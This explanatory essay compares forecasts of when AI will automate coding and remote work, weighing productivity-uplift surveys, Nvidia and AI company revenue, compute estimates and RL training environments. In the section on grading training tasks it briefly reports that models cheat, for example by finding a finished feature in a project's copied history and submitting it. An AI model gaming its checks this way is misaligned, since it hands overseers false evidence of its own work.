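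A survey by METR (2026) shows how much the wording matters. Between February and April 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median speed-up of 3x. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because a researcher might build an interactive dashboard much faster than usual when the project doesn't need one. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the early-2025 study had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

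Redwood Research said that if 4x were right in its sense, its median for the Automated Coder would drop from about four years away to about 1.3, mainly because models would have to be more capable than it had realised. It doubts the figure, and Anthropic's own system card gives some support for caution. In a separate survey about Mythos Preview, only one of 18 Anthropic employees thought that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic also looked into several early reports that the model had made a major research contribution on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than reported.

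Anthropic added that a 4x gain in productivity speeds up overall progress by less than 2x, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. The uplift model's date for the Automated Coder does not depend on uplift equaling overall progress, because the model uses uplift only as a measure of how close AI is to doing all the coding.

### How fast is uplift growing?

The doubling time matters most in the calculation, and the evidence for it is thin. The AI Futures Project starts from two Anthropic staff surveys, which gave 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x for Mythos Preview seven months later. The amount above 1 grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. That is nearly 3.6 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about two months. But Mythos Preview was well above the long-term trend in Anthropic's benchmark scores, so the AI Futures Project treated it as if it had arrived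 when the trend would have reached its score. This spreads the same growth over about a year and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

They argue that employees probably overestimate uplift, but that this matters less for the growth rate if the overestimate has stayed about the same. But the two surveys are not closely comparable. The 1.25x figure is the median of six answers from employees chosen because they used Anthropic's coding tool heavily. The 4x figure is the geometric mean from a poll of 130 people, according to METR.

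The starting point is also uncertain. In another Anthropic survey, the company's engineers and researchers reported a 50% productivity gain. If uplift had started at 1.5x instead of 1.25x, the same adjusted calculation would give a doubling time of nearly five months. That is close to the number Kokotajlo uses, though he got his by deferring partly to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both had the impression that uplift was growing more slowly than the surveys implied.

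METR's survey suggests slower growth. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3x as valuable in March 2025 and 2x as valuable in March 2026, which implies that the amount above 1 doubles about every seven months. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, that would put the Automated Coder in early 2029. But they expected only 2.5x by March 2027. At that rate, the amount above 1 would double about every 20 months, and the Automated Coder would not arrive until late 2033. The respondents were mostly outside the leading AI companies, only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and few of those who did are likely to be good at forecasting AI. Still, the range from late 2027 to late 2033 is a fair indication of how uncertain the growth rate is.

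### What the authors think they may have missed

The 2025 model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but Lifland forecast 2030 to allow for errors he had not found. He now thinks 2030 was the better estimate. He still adds time for unknown errors, though less than before because the authors have tested the new model more thoroughly.

Lifland also worries about the model's assumption that training data improves in step with algorithms. Some skills may be hard to teach with AI-generated data, and collecting enough examples from people could take longer. He guesses that modelling this properly would make the forecast a little later.

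Halstead suspects that the last obstacle to the Automated Coder could be making it reliable enough for engineers to trust. Models might have the necessary technical skill but still express too much or too little confidence in their answers, or do something other than what the engineers wanted. The uplift figures already include the time people lose to such problems. But if technical skill keeps improving faster than reliability, uplift could grow more slowly than the past trend suggests.

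The August revision also corrected an omission in the takeoff model. Earlier versions assumed that a better algorithm improves the AI immediately, but many such discoveries help only after a company trains a new model. The new version simulates those training runs, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead took the omission as a sign that there could be other delays nobody has thought of, so in a quarter of his simulations he made the step from the Automated Coder to TED-AI last at least six months.

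The forecast could be too slow because the model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip design and production. Halstead thinks including it would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely. Preliminary tests by the research group P-Zero also suggest that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If research taste is that close to the human level, coding may be closer as well.

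With Halstead's inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so his final forecast is 60% and 80%.

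## How do the Mechanize founders get to a later date?

Erdil starts from what the world pays for remote work and asks how long the AI industry would need to earn that much, whereas the AI Futures Project starts from how much AI helps programmers. His April 2025 median estimate of about 20 years came from this calculation and a rougher one about computing power. The reasoning is mainly his own, and Besiroglu and Barnett both expected faster change.

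### What all remote work is worth

Workers in the United States receive about 60% of national output as pay. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Erdil applied that share to total US pay and got about $7.4 trillion a year for remote work. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so he multiplied by four to get about $30 trillion for the world. He then used his judgement to cut this to $20 trillion, because most countries have a smaller share of remote jobs.

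The $20 trillion threshold measures what AI has automated, since customers pay only for work they have handed over. But it is accurate only if AI companies charge about as much as the workers used to earn. If competition pushes prices far below that, AI could be doing every remote job while the industry earns far less than $20 trillion.

### Three curves for Nvidia

Erdil used Nvidia's revenue to estimate how fast AI revenue was growing, because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to both AI labs and large technology companies. At the start of 2025, its sales were running at about $160 billion a year. They would have to grow 125-fold to reach $20 trillion. That is about seven doublings, which would take seven to eight years at roughly one doubling a year.

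Erdil did not expect growth to stay that fast. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had more than tripled in fiscal 2024, according to Epoch AI, and grew about 2.4-fold the year after. Erdil estimated that Nvidia's total revenue had grown linearly since early 2023, with the annual rate rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, annual revenue would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which he thought was far too pessimistic.

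Erdil's own forecast lies between the two. If revenue grew in a straight line, its growth rate would halve with each doubling. Erdil assumed the rate falls by about 30% instead, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. The table shows how much the forecast depends on that percentage if the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Length of the seventh doubling | Time to $20 trillion |
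|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 1 year | 7 years |
| 10% | 2 years | 10 years |
| 20% | 4 years | 15 years |
| 30% (Erdil's middle path) | 8.5 years | 26 years |
| 40% | 21 years | 52 years |
| 50% (straight line) | 64 years | 127 years |

The middle path takes 26 years in the table, and would take about 20 if the first doubling took nine months. The straight line takes less than 250 years because the table's one-year doubling adds revenue faster than Nvidia was adding it. Erdil argued that the exact 30% did not matter because any slowdown at all would put full automation decades away, but in the table it takes 10 to 15 years if growth falls by only 10% or 20% with each doubling.

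The $20 trillion threshold matters too, because the last doublings are the slowest. If AI companies could do all remote work for a tenth of what it costs now, they would need only $2 trillion a year, which the middle path would reach in about six years.

Erdil expected a slowdown because one followed the dotcom boom. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and is still below $10 trillion. After inflation, Erdil counted at most two more doublings since 2000. His $10 trillion upper limit would allow nearly three, but either way growth slowed by roughly a factor of ten.

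This is only one precedent, and AI companies could have more room to grow than internet companies did. Internet companies mostly competed for spending on things like advertising and shopping, while AI companies could in principle earn a large share of all wages. Erdil agrees that AI may eventually escape the limits that stopped the dotcom boom, but only after it has automated much of the economy.

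### Comparing chips with brains

Erdil's other calculation estimates when the world will have enough computing power to replace remote workers. He measured computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations that a chip performs. He assumed that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024, performs about the same number, so on this estimate one chip has about as much computing power as one brain.

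Erdil thinks it is misleading to assume, as people often do, that once AI can do a job, it will do it far faster and more cheaply than a person. His reason is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Much of what people find hard is easy to automate, while much of what they do without thinking is very hard to automate. Evolution had a very long time to make brains good at seeing, moving and coping with surprises, but never optimised them for long division. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than 10 times faster at agent-like work, such as the web research and report writing done by OpenAI's Deep Research tool. He expected this advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on more of what brains do well. The first AI systems able to do all remote work would then need at least as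 much computation as the people they replaced.

Erdil estimated that in 20 years a dollar would buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if chips kept getting cheaper at the present rate. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year, or about 10²⁶ per second. That is about 12 times the computing power of the world's eight billion human brains, which comes to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second. Erdil put the ratio at ten. Nobody knows whether AI will use computation more or less efficiently than brains do, so he took this as a reasonable default point for AI work to overtake human work in economic importance.

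All of Nvidia's data-centre chips together had about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second at the end of 2024. To reach 10²⁶ in 20 years, the total would have to grow by about 66% a year. Recent growth has been much faster. Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running at the end of 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The table shows when, at each pace, there would be enough computing power to match every human brain.

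| Computation an AI worker needs | At the pace Erdil's figures imply | At 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a brain | 2035 | 2030 |
| One brain | 2040 | 2032 |
| Ten brains | 2044 | 2035 |

A tenfold change in the requirement moves the date by about four and a half years at Erdil's pace and by about two and a half years at the recent pace. His 20-year estimate is close to the bottom of the first column, so it already allows for AI workers that need about ten times as much computation as people do.

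Meeting the dates in the second column would be very expensive. If prices follow Erdil's trend, matching every brain by 2032 would cost well over $10 trillion a year, a sum he called enormous even for 2045. Nobody would spend that much without expecting AI to earn it back, so this calculation depends on the revenue forecast.

The comparison with every brain in the world also makes the task look harder than it is. Most people don't have remote jobs, and people with remote jobs work only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If a billion people do remote work, which is probably an overestimate, AI systems running day and night would need about 1/34 of the computing power needed to match every brain. At Erdil's pace, there would be enough by about 2033, if doing one person's job takes as much computing power as one brain.

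### How many agents can the chips run?

Epoch AI has since made a more direct estimate, based on how many copies of real models the coming chips could run. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production. They calculated that the hardware shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run agents based on the most capable models for as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same hardware could match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

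These numbers allow a rough check of Erdil's assumption of one chip per brain. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the number of top-tier agents running at any moment at 33 million to 171 million. If growth continues at the recent pace, the world will have about 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, so each chip would run between a third of an agent and nearly two, which is close to Erdil's assumption. With the cheaper model, each chip would run about 19 agents.

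AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also expected 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, but assumed AI would use them much more efficiently. In that forecast, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of its AI at 50 times human speed. If the company had a fifth of the world's chips, each of the chips running those copies would do the thinking of about 40 people.

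None of the agents in Epoch's estimate can do every remote job, and Moravec's paradox is about the jobs still to be automated. Erdil could reasonably argue that the hardest of these jobs will need more computation than today's agents use. But agents are becoming more efficient at work they can already do. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The same amount of computing power could therefore run nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

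### How confident was Erdil?

Erdil left a 30% chance of full automation within ten years because it would happen if revenue kept growing at the same rate. He called his arguments against a software-only intelligence explosion "not very strong", and thought such an explosion would be about as likely as not if they failed. He put its overall chance at about 10%, so he must have thought his arguments were roughly 80% likely to hold.

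Even if such an explosion always led to full automation within the decade, it would account for only 10 of the 30 percentage points. The other 20 must come mainly from revenue growing for years without the slowdown he expected, so revenue data matter a great deal to his forecast.

### Nvidia since the forecast

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, up from $96.2 billion the quarter before and $57.0 billion a year earlier. The latest figure is equivalent to $463 billion a year. The three curves, starting from $160 billion at the beginning of 2025, would have given the following.

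| | Annual rate, autumn 2026 | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $300 billion | 36% |
| Middle path, first doubling in a year | $475 billion | 73% |
| Exponential, $20 trillion in 7 to 8 years | $460–535 billion | 83–99% |
| Actual | $463 billion | 103% |

The straight line was clearly wrong. The other two curves have hardly separated yet, and the actual level fits both. (The version of the middle path that takes exactly 20 years starts faster, and would already be at about $615 billion.)

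The growth rate distinguishes them better. In Erdil's middle path, growth slows throughout. Nvidia's growth was about 60% a year for most of 2025, which looked like the slowdown he expected, but it then rose to 103%. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter. That would be a 12% rise, down from 20% in the latest quarter, so growth may be about to slow again.

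Repeating Erdil's calculation from the latest quarter gives an earlier date. Nvidia's revenue now needs about 5.4 doublings to reach $20 trillion, instead of seven. With no slowdown, it would get there in early 2032. If the next doubling takes a year and growth then falls by 30% with each doubling, it would get there in about 2040. The same assumptions gave 2051 when starting from the beginning of 2025, so less than two years of data have made the date eleven years earlier.

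But Nvidia's revenue is an awkward measure of automation, because it shows what companies spend on AI, not what AI earns. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, less than half of Nvidia's current sales. Nvidia's customers are buying chips for work they expect AI to do later. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $900.9 billion, about eleven times its annualized revenue, to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing capacity and related infrastructure. If AI companies' revenue disappoints, Nvidia's could fall as quickly as it rose.

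### What AI companies earn

AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled to a full year. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. According to You and Bye, it then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, which they consider about as fast as any company of that size has ever grown, or faster. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion, and in late November Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's at about $70 billion. Their combined run rate had grown about fivefold in eleven months.

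Erdil wrote in April 2025 that he would be surprised if the AI industry's revenue continued to at least double every year for the next eight years. So far it has more than doubled each year, but fewer than two of the eight years have passed.

Erdil also said that revenue per chip had stayed fairly constant since ChatGPT, although models had become much more capable. AI companies were earning more because they were running more chips. In 2025 the industry was earning perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year from a few million H100-equivalents, or about $10,000 for each, which is close to the world's output per person. He expected no dramatic increase in revenue per chip until AI had automated the whole economy, and thought it might even fall by 2030.

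He was right through 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing power at the end of that year at 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic's at 1.19 million. Their combined revenue of $30 billion works out to about $10,000 per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's revenue per chip seems to have fallen during the year, from around $16,000 to $12,000, because its computing power grew faster than its revenue.

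Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue per chip rose in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their chip counts have grown at about those rates, the two companies now use 8 to 10 million H100-equivalents and bring in $15,000 to $20,000 of revenue from each. This estimate is rough, because Epoch's figures for both companies at the end of 2025 could be off by 20% to 45%, and nobody outside the companies knows how many chips they have added since.

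Anthropic's accounts support the same conclusion. At the end of 2025, its optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, it was spending on computing at an annual rate of about $40 billion, and a month into the quarter its annualized revenue was already $65 billion.

Revenue per chip shows no sign of having risen across the whole industry. If the stock of running chips has kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it reached about 29 million H100-equivalents in August 2026, and a $200 billion generative AI market comes to about $7,000 for each. That understates what generative AI earns per chip, because companies also use many of these chips for other things, such as choosing advertisements. But it gives little reason to think that AI in general has become far more valuable per chip.

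A doubling at the two leading companies is more than Erdil expected, but less than the 10- or 100-fold jump he was arguing against. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Erdil suspected in 2025 that supply was the main limit on revenue. When chips are scarce, companies can charge more for each and save them for their best-paying customers, so revenue per chip can rise even if AI has not become much more efficient.

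Li and Bye show that if companies used only 20% of the coming chips' computing power to serve paying customers, at current prices, they would earn $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If leading AI companies' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So either demand will have to grow even faster than it has, or prices will fall, or some of the chips will stand idle.

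### How revenue supports an early date

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates revenue, as one of its three ways of dating the Automated Coder. It uses the revenue of the leading AI company, excluding Nvidia. So far that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single score. The best models currently gain about 15 points a year. The project expects revenue growth to slow soon, so its median for the current rate is 5 to 7 times a year instead of 10. It then guesses how much the leading company will be earning when it first has an Automated Coder, and works out when revenue will reach that level.

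So both sides accept that revenue is growing fast and expect that growth to slow. The main difference is how far they have to extrapolate that growth. Suppose a company with an Automated Coder would earn $1 trillion a year, and start from Anthropic's $81 billion at the end of October 2026. The first column below keeps growth at fivefold a year. The second starts at the same pace and applies Erdil's 30% slowdown with each doubling.

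| Revenue to reach | Fivefold growth throughout | Growth falls 30% with each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| $20 trillion | Early 2030 | About 2043 |

Erdil's slowdown delays the $1 trillion revenue mark by only about a year, because that mark is fewer than four doublings away, but it delays the $20 trillion mark by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project could therefore accept his slowdown and still forecast an early Automated Coder. It expects automated AI research to make it possible to automate the rest of remote work, so its forecast does not require revenue to reach $20 trillion first. Erdil doubts that automated AI research would have this effect, so his forecast depends on revenue growth all the way to $20 trillion.

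The choice of company also matters, because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, and a company cannot keep gaining on its rivals forever. Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion to $81 billion between the end of July and the end of October. That is about 2.4-fold growth a year, well below the 5- to 7-fold that the AI Futures Project assumes. Anthropic also warned in its own filing that growth could slow sharply (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). But Epoch AI had also seen signs of a slowdown early in 2026, from 10-fold growth a year to 7-fold, and Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in a single quarter.

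You and Bye suggest that the surge in 2026 may have come from coding agents becoming good enough for everyday use in late 2025. ChatGPT produced a similar burst for OpenAI, whose revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and threefold in 2024. If each new ability speeds up revenue growth only until customers have adopted it, long-term growth depends on how many more such abilities are coming and how soon. AI companies could earn enough from programming to fit the AI Futures Project's forecast for the Automated Coder, but their revenue could still level off far below $20 trillion if AI were slow to learn the other remote jobs.

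## Will scaling and reinforcement learning produce agents that can hold a remote job?

To hold a remote job, an AI would have to plan over weeks, remember what it has learned, recover from its own mistakes, work with colleagues and use ordinary software through a screen. People in this debate call these abilities together agency. In 2025 both sides thought models were weak at it and expected more training to help. They disagreed about how much training models would need and how much of that training people would have to prepare by hand.

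### Not enough of the right data

In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) asked why models that already beat most engineers at short, well-defined coding problems still needed constant supervision from the engineers who used them. The Mechanize founders accept that models learn far less efficiently than brains do, but they don't think this dooms the whole approach, as some sceptics do. They concluded that models need much more data of the right kind, because large amounts of data and compute have repeatedly beaten clever hand-designed methods.

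The founders thought AI companies in 2025 lacked the data to train capable agents, just as nobody could have trained GPT-4 on the text available in 1980, however many chips they had. The internet happened to contain enough text to teach models to write. It also holds plenty of finished programs and reports, but few records of the weeks of work behind them. *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) gives another example of compute not making up for missing data. AlphaGo Zero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, used more training compute than GPT-3 but could only play Go, because it had trained only on Go.

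In their plan, a model first learns from records of professionals doing the job, then practises in RL environments. The records come first because a model that fails every attempt gets the same score every time, which leaves RL with nothing to reinforce. Learning from the records gets the model to succeed occasionally.

In 2025, RL produced models that were good at the tasks they had practised and much worse at others. The Mechanize founders blamed the narrow range of training environments. They expected training on a wide enough variety to produce general skills instead of a separate trick for each task. Such a model could eventually learn on the job from its own successes and failures, as a new employee does.

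This makes agency sound like an engineering project, but Besiroglu gave Patel one reason in an interview to expect it to take decades. Over the previous decade, AI had gained a major new ability about every three years: game playing, then language, then reasoning and coding. Training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over the same period, or about three for each ability. He thought it could grow by only three or four more orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would be enough for one more major ability, and he could think of several that remote work might still need.

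The answer depends heavily on how many abilities AI still lacks. In his debate with Erdil, Barnett suggested that if only three or four were left, the same kind of count would give 10 to 15 years. Erdil thought the list would keep growing, because each time AI masters something that looked decisive, people notice something else it lacks. They also discussed a puzzle in which a model had to find a password in one of 16 numbered files, and each look cost money. The rules implied that the password was in the last file, but even reasoning models opened files at random.

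### Building and grading one task

Suppose a company wants to teach a model to extend an online shop's software. An engineer copies the shop's code from a certain date into a sealed virtual computer with the usual programming tools. The engineer then writes a prompt telling the model to add a button that lets staff download a month's orders as a spreadsheet, with refunds shown as negative amounts.

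The grader runs tests that the model cannot see. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the feature works. One of these might download the data for a month that includes a refund and check the total. Others already pass and must keep passing, so that a model gets no credit for adding a button that breaks the checkout.

The model then attempts the task, say, 64 times. If three attempts pass, training makes the choices in those three more likely. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build environments, and heard that labs want the model to pass at least 2% to 3% of the time. One person suggested dropping a task once the model passes about 70% of the time.

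Models also find ways to cheat. If the copied project includes its later history, a model may find the finished feature there and submit it. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to cheating the most important quality of an environment. Tests can also unfairly reject correct work, for example by requiring a particular name in a web address that the task doesn't mention.

Environments for office work often contain copies of familiar programs. A model might have to make a table of revenue by region in a copy of Excel, and the grader compares it with a correct one. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack can cost around $300,000. One lab researcher complained that many copies on sale are too buggy to be useful.

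### What tests miss

Two versions of the spreadsheet button could pass every test even if one uses the shop's existing refund code and the other contains a copy of it. If somebody changes the refund rules in the original code a year later and not in the copy, the second version's spreadsheets will be wrong. To measure maintainability directly, a grader would have to continue the project for a year and see how much trouble each version caused. The second AI model in Mechanize's graders can check for duplicated code, but it may give the same work different marks on different runs.

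Vague requests are harder still. If a client says only that the orders page is confusing, a good engineer asks who uses it and what for, so the environment needs a simulated client who can answer and a grader that can tell useful questions from pointless ones. Mechanize builds some tasks with simulated colleagues, and counts it as a genuine failure if a model settles an important design question without asking them.

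Besiroglu and colleagues point out that no simple scoring script could measure whether an AI would be an effective lawyer. If each occupation needs its own experts to work out how to grade an AI's work, automation would spread gradually, as the founders expect.

### The "GPT-3 moment"

Before GPT-3, developers usually had to train a language model separately for each use. GPT-3 had learned from so much text that a few examples in the prompt were often enough. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predicted that training across thousands of varied environments would let agents adapt to new tasks in the same way.

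The Mechanize founders estimated how much practice this would take from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model that had trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, a person would need nearly six years to do them all without a break. Using a thousand times as much RL compute would raise RL spending to what leading companies spent on initial training on text. A model trained with that much compute would need tasks that take a person about 6,000 years, if it repeated each one as often as DeepSeek-R1 did. The founders rounded this up to 10,000 years, about as much human work as went into the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

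Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours. That would take 11 million tasks of eight hours each, or about 500,000 tasks of a working month each. If each task took one person a week to make, Mechanize's staff of about 35 would finish fewer than 2,000 a year, even with everyone making them.

The founders proposed replication training as a solution, in which a model writes its own version of an existing program. The internet is full of software to copy, and the grader only has to check that the two versions behave identically. To reproduce a large encryption program, for example, a model has to follow long instructions exactly, notice its own errors and keep going through work that might take people months. Mechanize launched a similar test in May 2026. According to Ifeng (2026), the test gives a coding agent 24 hours to write from scratch a Game Boy Advance emulator, a program that imitates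 the handheld games console.

Barnett and colleagues acknowledged that thorough tests still take a lot of work, and that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly. They also doubted that replication training would be enough to automate all labour, because a model could become an excellent coder without learning to manage people or plan outside software. They saw replication training as a step towards some later method.

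Two months later, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argued against spending too little on making tasks. They expected that within a year, an attempt at a typical task would produce about 500,000 tokens (pieces of text). At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would bring the total to $2,400. Saving a few hundred dollars on a task's design would make little sense if a bad task wasted that much compute. They predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely more on full-time experts.

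Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a somewhat lower usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task. At $2,000 each, 500,000 tasks would cost $1 billion, although month-long tasks would probably cost more to make. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a single year. The companies can afford the tasks, but Barber and Denain found that the companies struggle to produce more of them without lowering their quality.

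### Among the first jobs and the last

Erdil and colleagues expected AI to write nearly all code soon, but did not expect most software engineers to lose their jobs at that point. They expected engineers to spend more time deciding what to build, planning, testing and coordinating with other teams. Compilers, which turn readable code into machine instructions, have long written nearly all machine code. In 2000 a web developer needed a lot of custom code to make a page that kept loading as the reader scrolled. By 2025 a few lines were enough, and employment in software engineering had grown.

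They count software engineering as fully automated only when technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise. To reach that point, AI would have to do nearly everything a person can do at a computer. They therefore think software engineering may be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate and one of the last that it finishes automating, after it has taken over a large share of other white-collar jobs.

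This is partly a matter of definition. If an engineer's job expands to include whatever related work AI can't yet do, the job will last until AI can do all of it. By that definition, accountancy might last just as long. The comparison with compilers is also limited, because compilers still can't decide what to build, while the founders expect that AI eventually will.

The claim could be true even if an Automated Coder arrives early, because a company with one could still employ people with software expertise to decide what the company needs.

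### Why agency might come sooner

Kokotajlo thought a few more tenfold increases in training on long tasks might be enough. In March 2025 Erdil said he would change his mind if he saw a clear, rapid trend on a test of agency that he trusted. The *AI 2027* authors think time horizons come closest to such a trend. But the tests used to measure time horizons consist mostly of software tasks that a computer can score. METR (2025) warned that models trained with automatic rewards may do better on automatically scored tasks than on other work. Steady growth in time horizons is therefore better evidence about software work that a computer can score than about agency in general.

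In August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who is not one of the *AI 2027* authors, argued in detail for faster progress on the Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. He thinks environments have improved since 2024 mainly because companies know better what to build and use huge amounts of AI labour to build it. He also thinks that removing the last two doublings of human-expert data would not have made a huge difference. He supports this with a guess that the leading companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data.

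Patel answered that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil is only about 1.5% of it. He also pointed to the reported price of Google's deal with Mechanize. Neither figure is conclusive, because the amount companies spend on something is not a reliable measure of how much it helps them.

Published research shows that AI can do some of this work. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, agree with the founders that a shortage of tasks with reliable tests is holding back the training of coding agents, so they built an automatic system that collects such tasks from real software projects. Chen, Chawa and colleagues (2026), in *MindForge*, used AI agents to set up the environments and write the scripts that check whether a bug is fixed, and tried this on about 3,900 code changes in four programming languages. Both projects start from code that people have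 written and repaired. They could supply far more tasks like the spreadsheet button, but they help much less with the problem of the vague client.

Greenblatt does not expect AI-built environments to cause a sudden jump. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), he argued that better environments had already contributed to recent progress, so companies would need further improvements just to keep up the pace. He also argued that AI would help people build environments long before it could build good ones alone, which would spread the benefit over years. This is also an objection to the founders' "GPT-3 moment", since gradual improvement may never produce a visible leap.

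The *AI 2027* forecast depends on AI learning to do research before most other work, and Greenblatt thinks AI research is unusually easy for models to practise. A company can ask a model to train a small AI faster, or hide a bug in a training program and check whether the model finds it. He expects decisions about very large experiments to be the hardest part, because a company can run only a few of them. If models learn enough to do the research anyway, they could look for whatever is still missing, including better ways to train agents.

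### Why time horizons might grow faster and faster

Steady improvement could produce accelerating time horizons. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its steps, and any mistake it fails to repair ruins the task. It then has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. If it learns to repair 90% of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and that length rises to about 690 steps. If it repairs 99%, the length rises to about 6,900. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the time horizon by ten, as much as going from no repairs to 90%.

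Real mistakes are not so evenly spread, but this is close to Lifland's intuition that planning and error correction help with every part of a long task. His other argument, that eventually no task will be too long for AI, implies an infinite time horizon. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so at some point growth must be faster than exponential.

This argument does not show when the curve will bend. Lifland told AXRP that, as an early sign, he expects success rates to start falling less steeply as tasks get longer. He said this did not seem to be happening yet.

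### When a longer job is a different job

The arithmetic assumes that a long task is a short task with more steps. Software engineer Steve Newman disputes this in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. He and two friends built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, or one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fix problems as they came up. Newman's next company, Scalyr, took about 100 person-years, and he thinks the habits that worked on the first project would have been useless or harmful on the second.

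At Scalyr, Newman had to read a month's worth of failures and find one change that would prevent a whole category of them. When the largest customer left, the company spent months choosing a new strategy and years carrying it out. He learned how to do much of this on earlier large projects and on the job. An AI can't build up that knowledge if it forgets what it learned when each task ends.

Newman thinks AI will not fully automate software engineering until it can lead 100-person-year projects. Starting from time horizons of about two hours, he counted roughly 16 doublings to reach that point. If each doubling takes seven months, AI would get there around the beginning of 2035 and need a few more years to become reliable. At four months each, it would get there in the early 2030s. By the time AXRP interviewed Lifland, METR's latest figure was about 14 hours, which leaves about 14 doublings,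 or between four and a half and just over eight years at those rates. Newman's objection therefore rules out the very fastest forecasts more clearly than it supports Erdil's date of 2045.

It also matters less for AI research than for software engineering. A reader who works on language models replied that research projects usually last three or four months and rarely more than nine. If so, AI could take over a lot of research without ever being able to run a project like Scalyr.

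### From checkable work to other work

The evidence on how far skills carry over between tasks is mixed. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but improve a model's other abilities less than other tasks do. Greenblatt argues that models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 even at work that is hard to check, such as essay writing, and he struggles to think of any kind of mental work where they haven't. But companies also train models on human judgements of hard-to-check work, so the essays may have improved for that reason rather than through practice at coding.

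Greenblatt's best example of learning on the job is a model learning a large, unfamiliar program. He estimates that in about an hour a current model can understand the program as well as a person would after a few weeks. Its understanding then stops improving, and it understands the program much less well than someone who has worked on it for two years. Models from 2024 and early 2025 understood a program only about as well as a person does on their first day.

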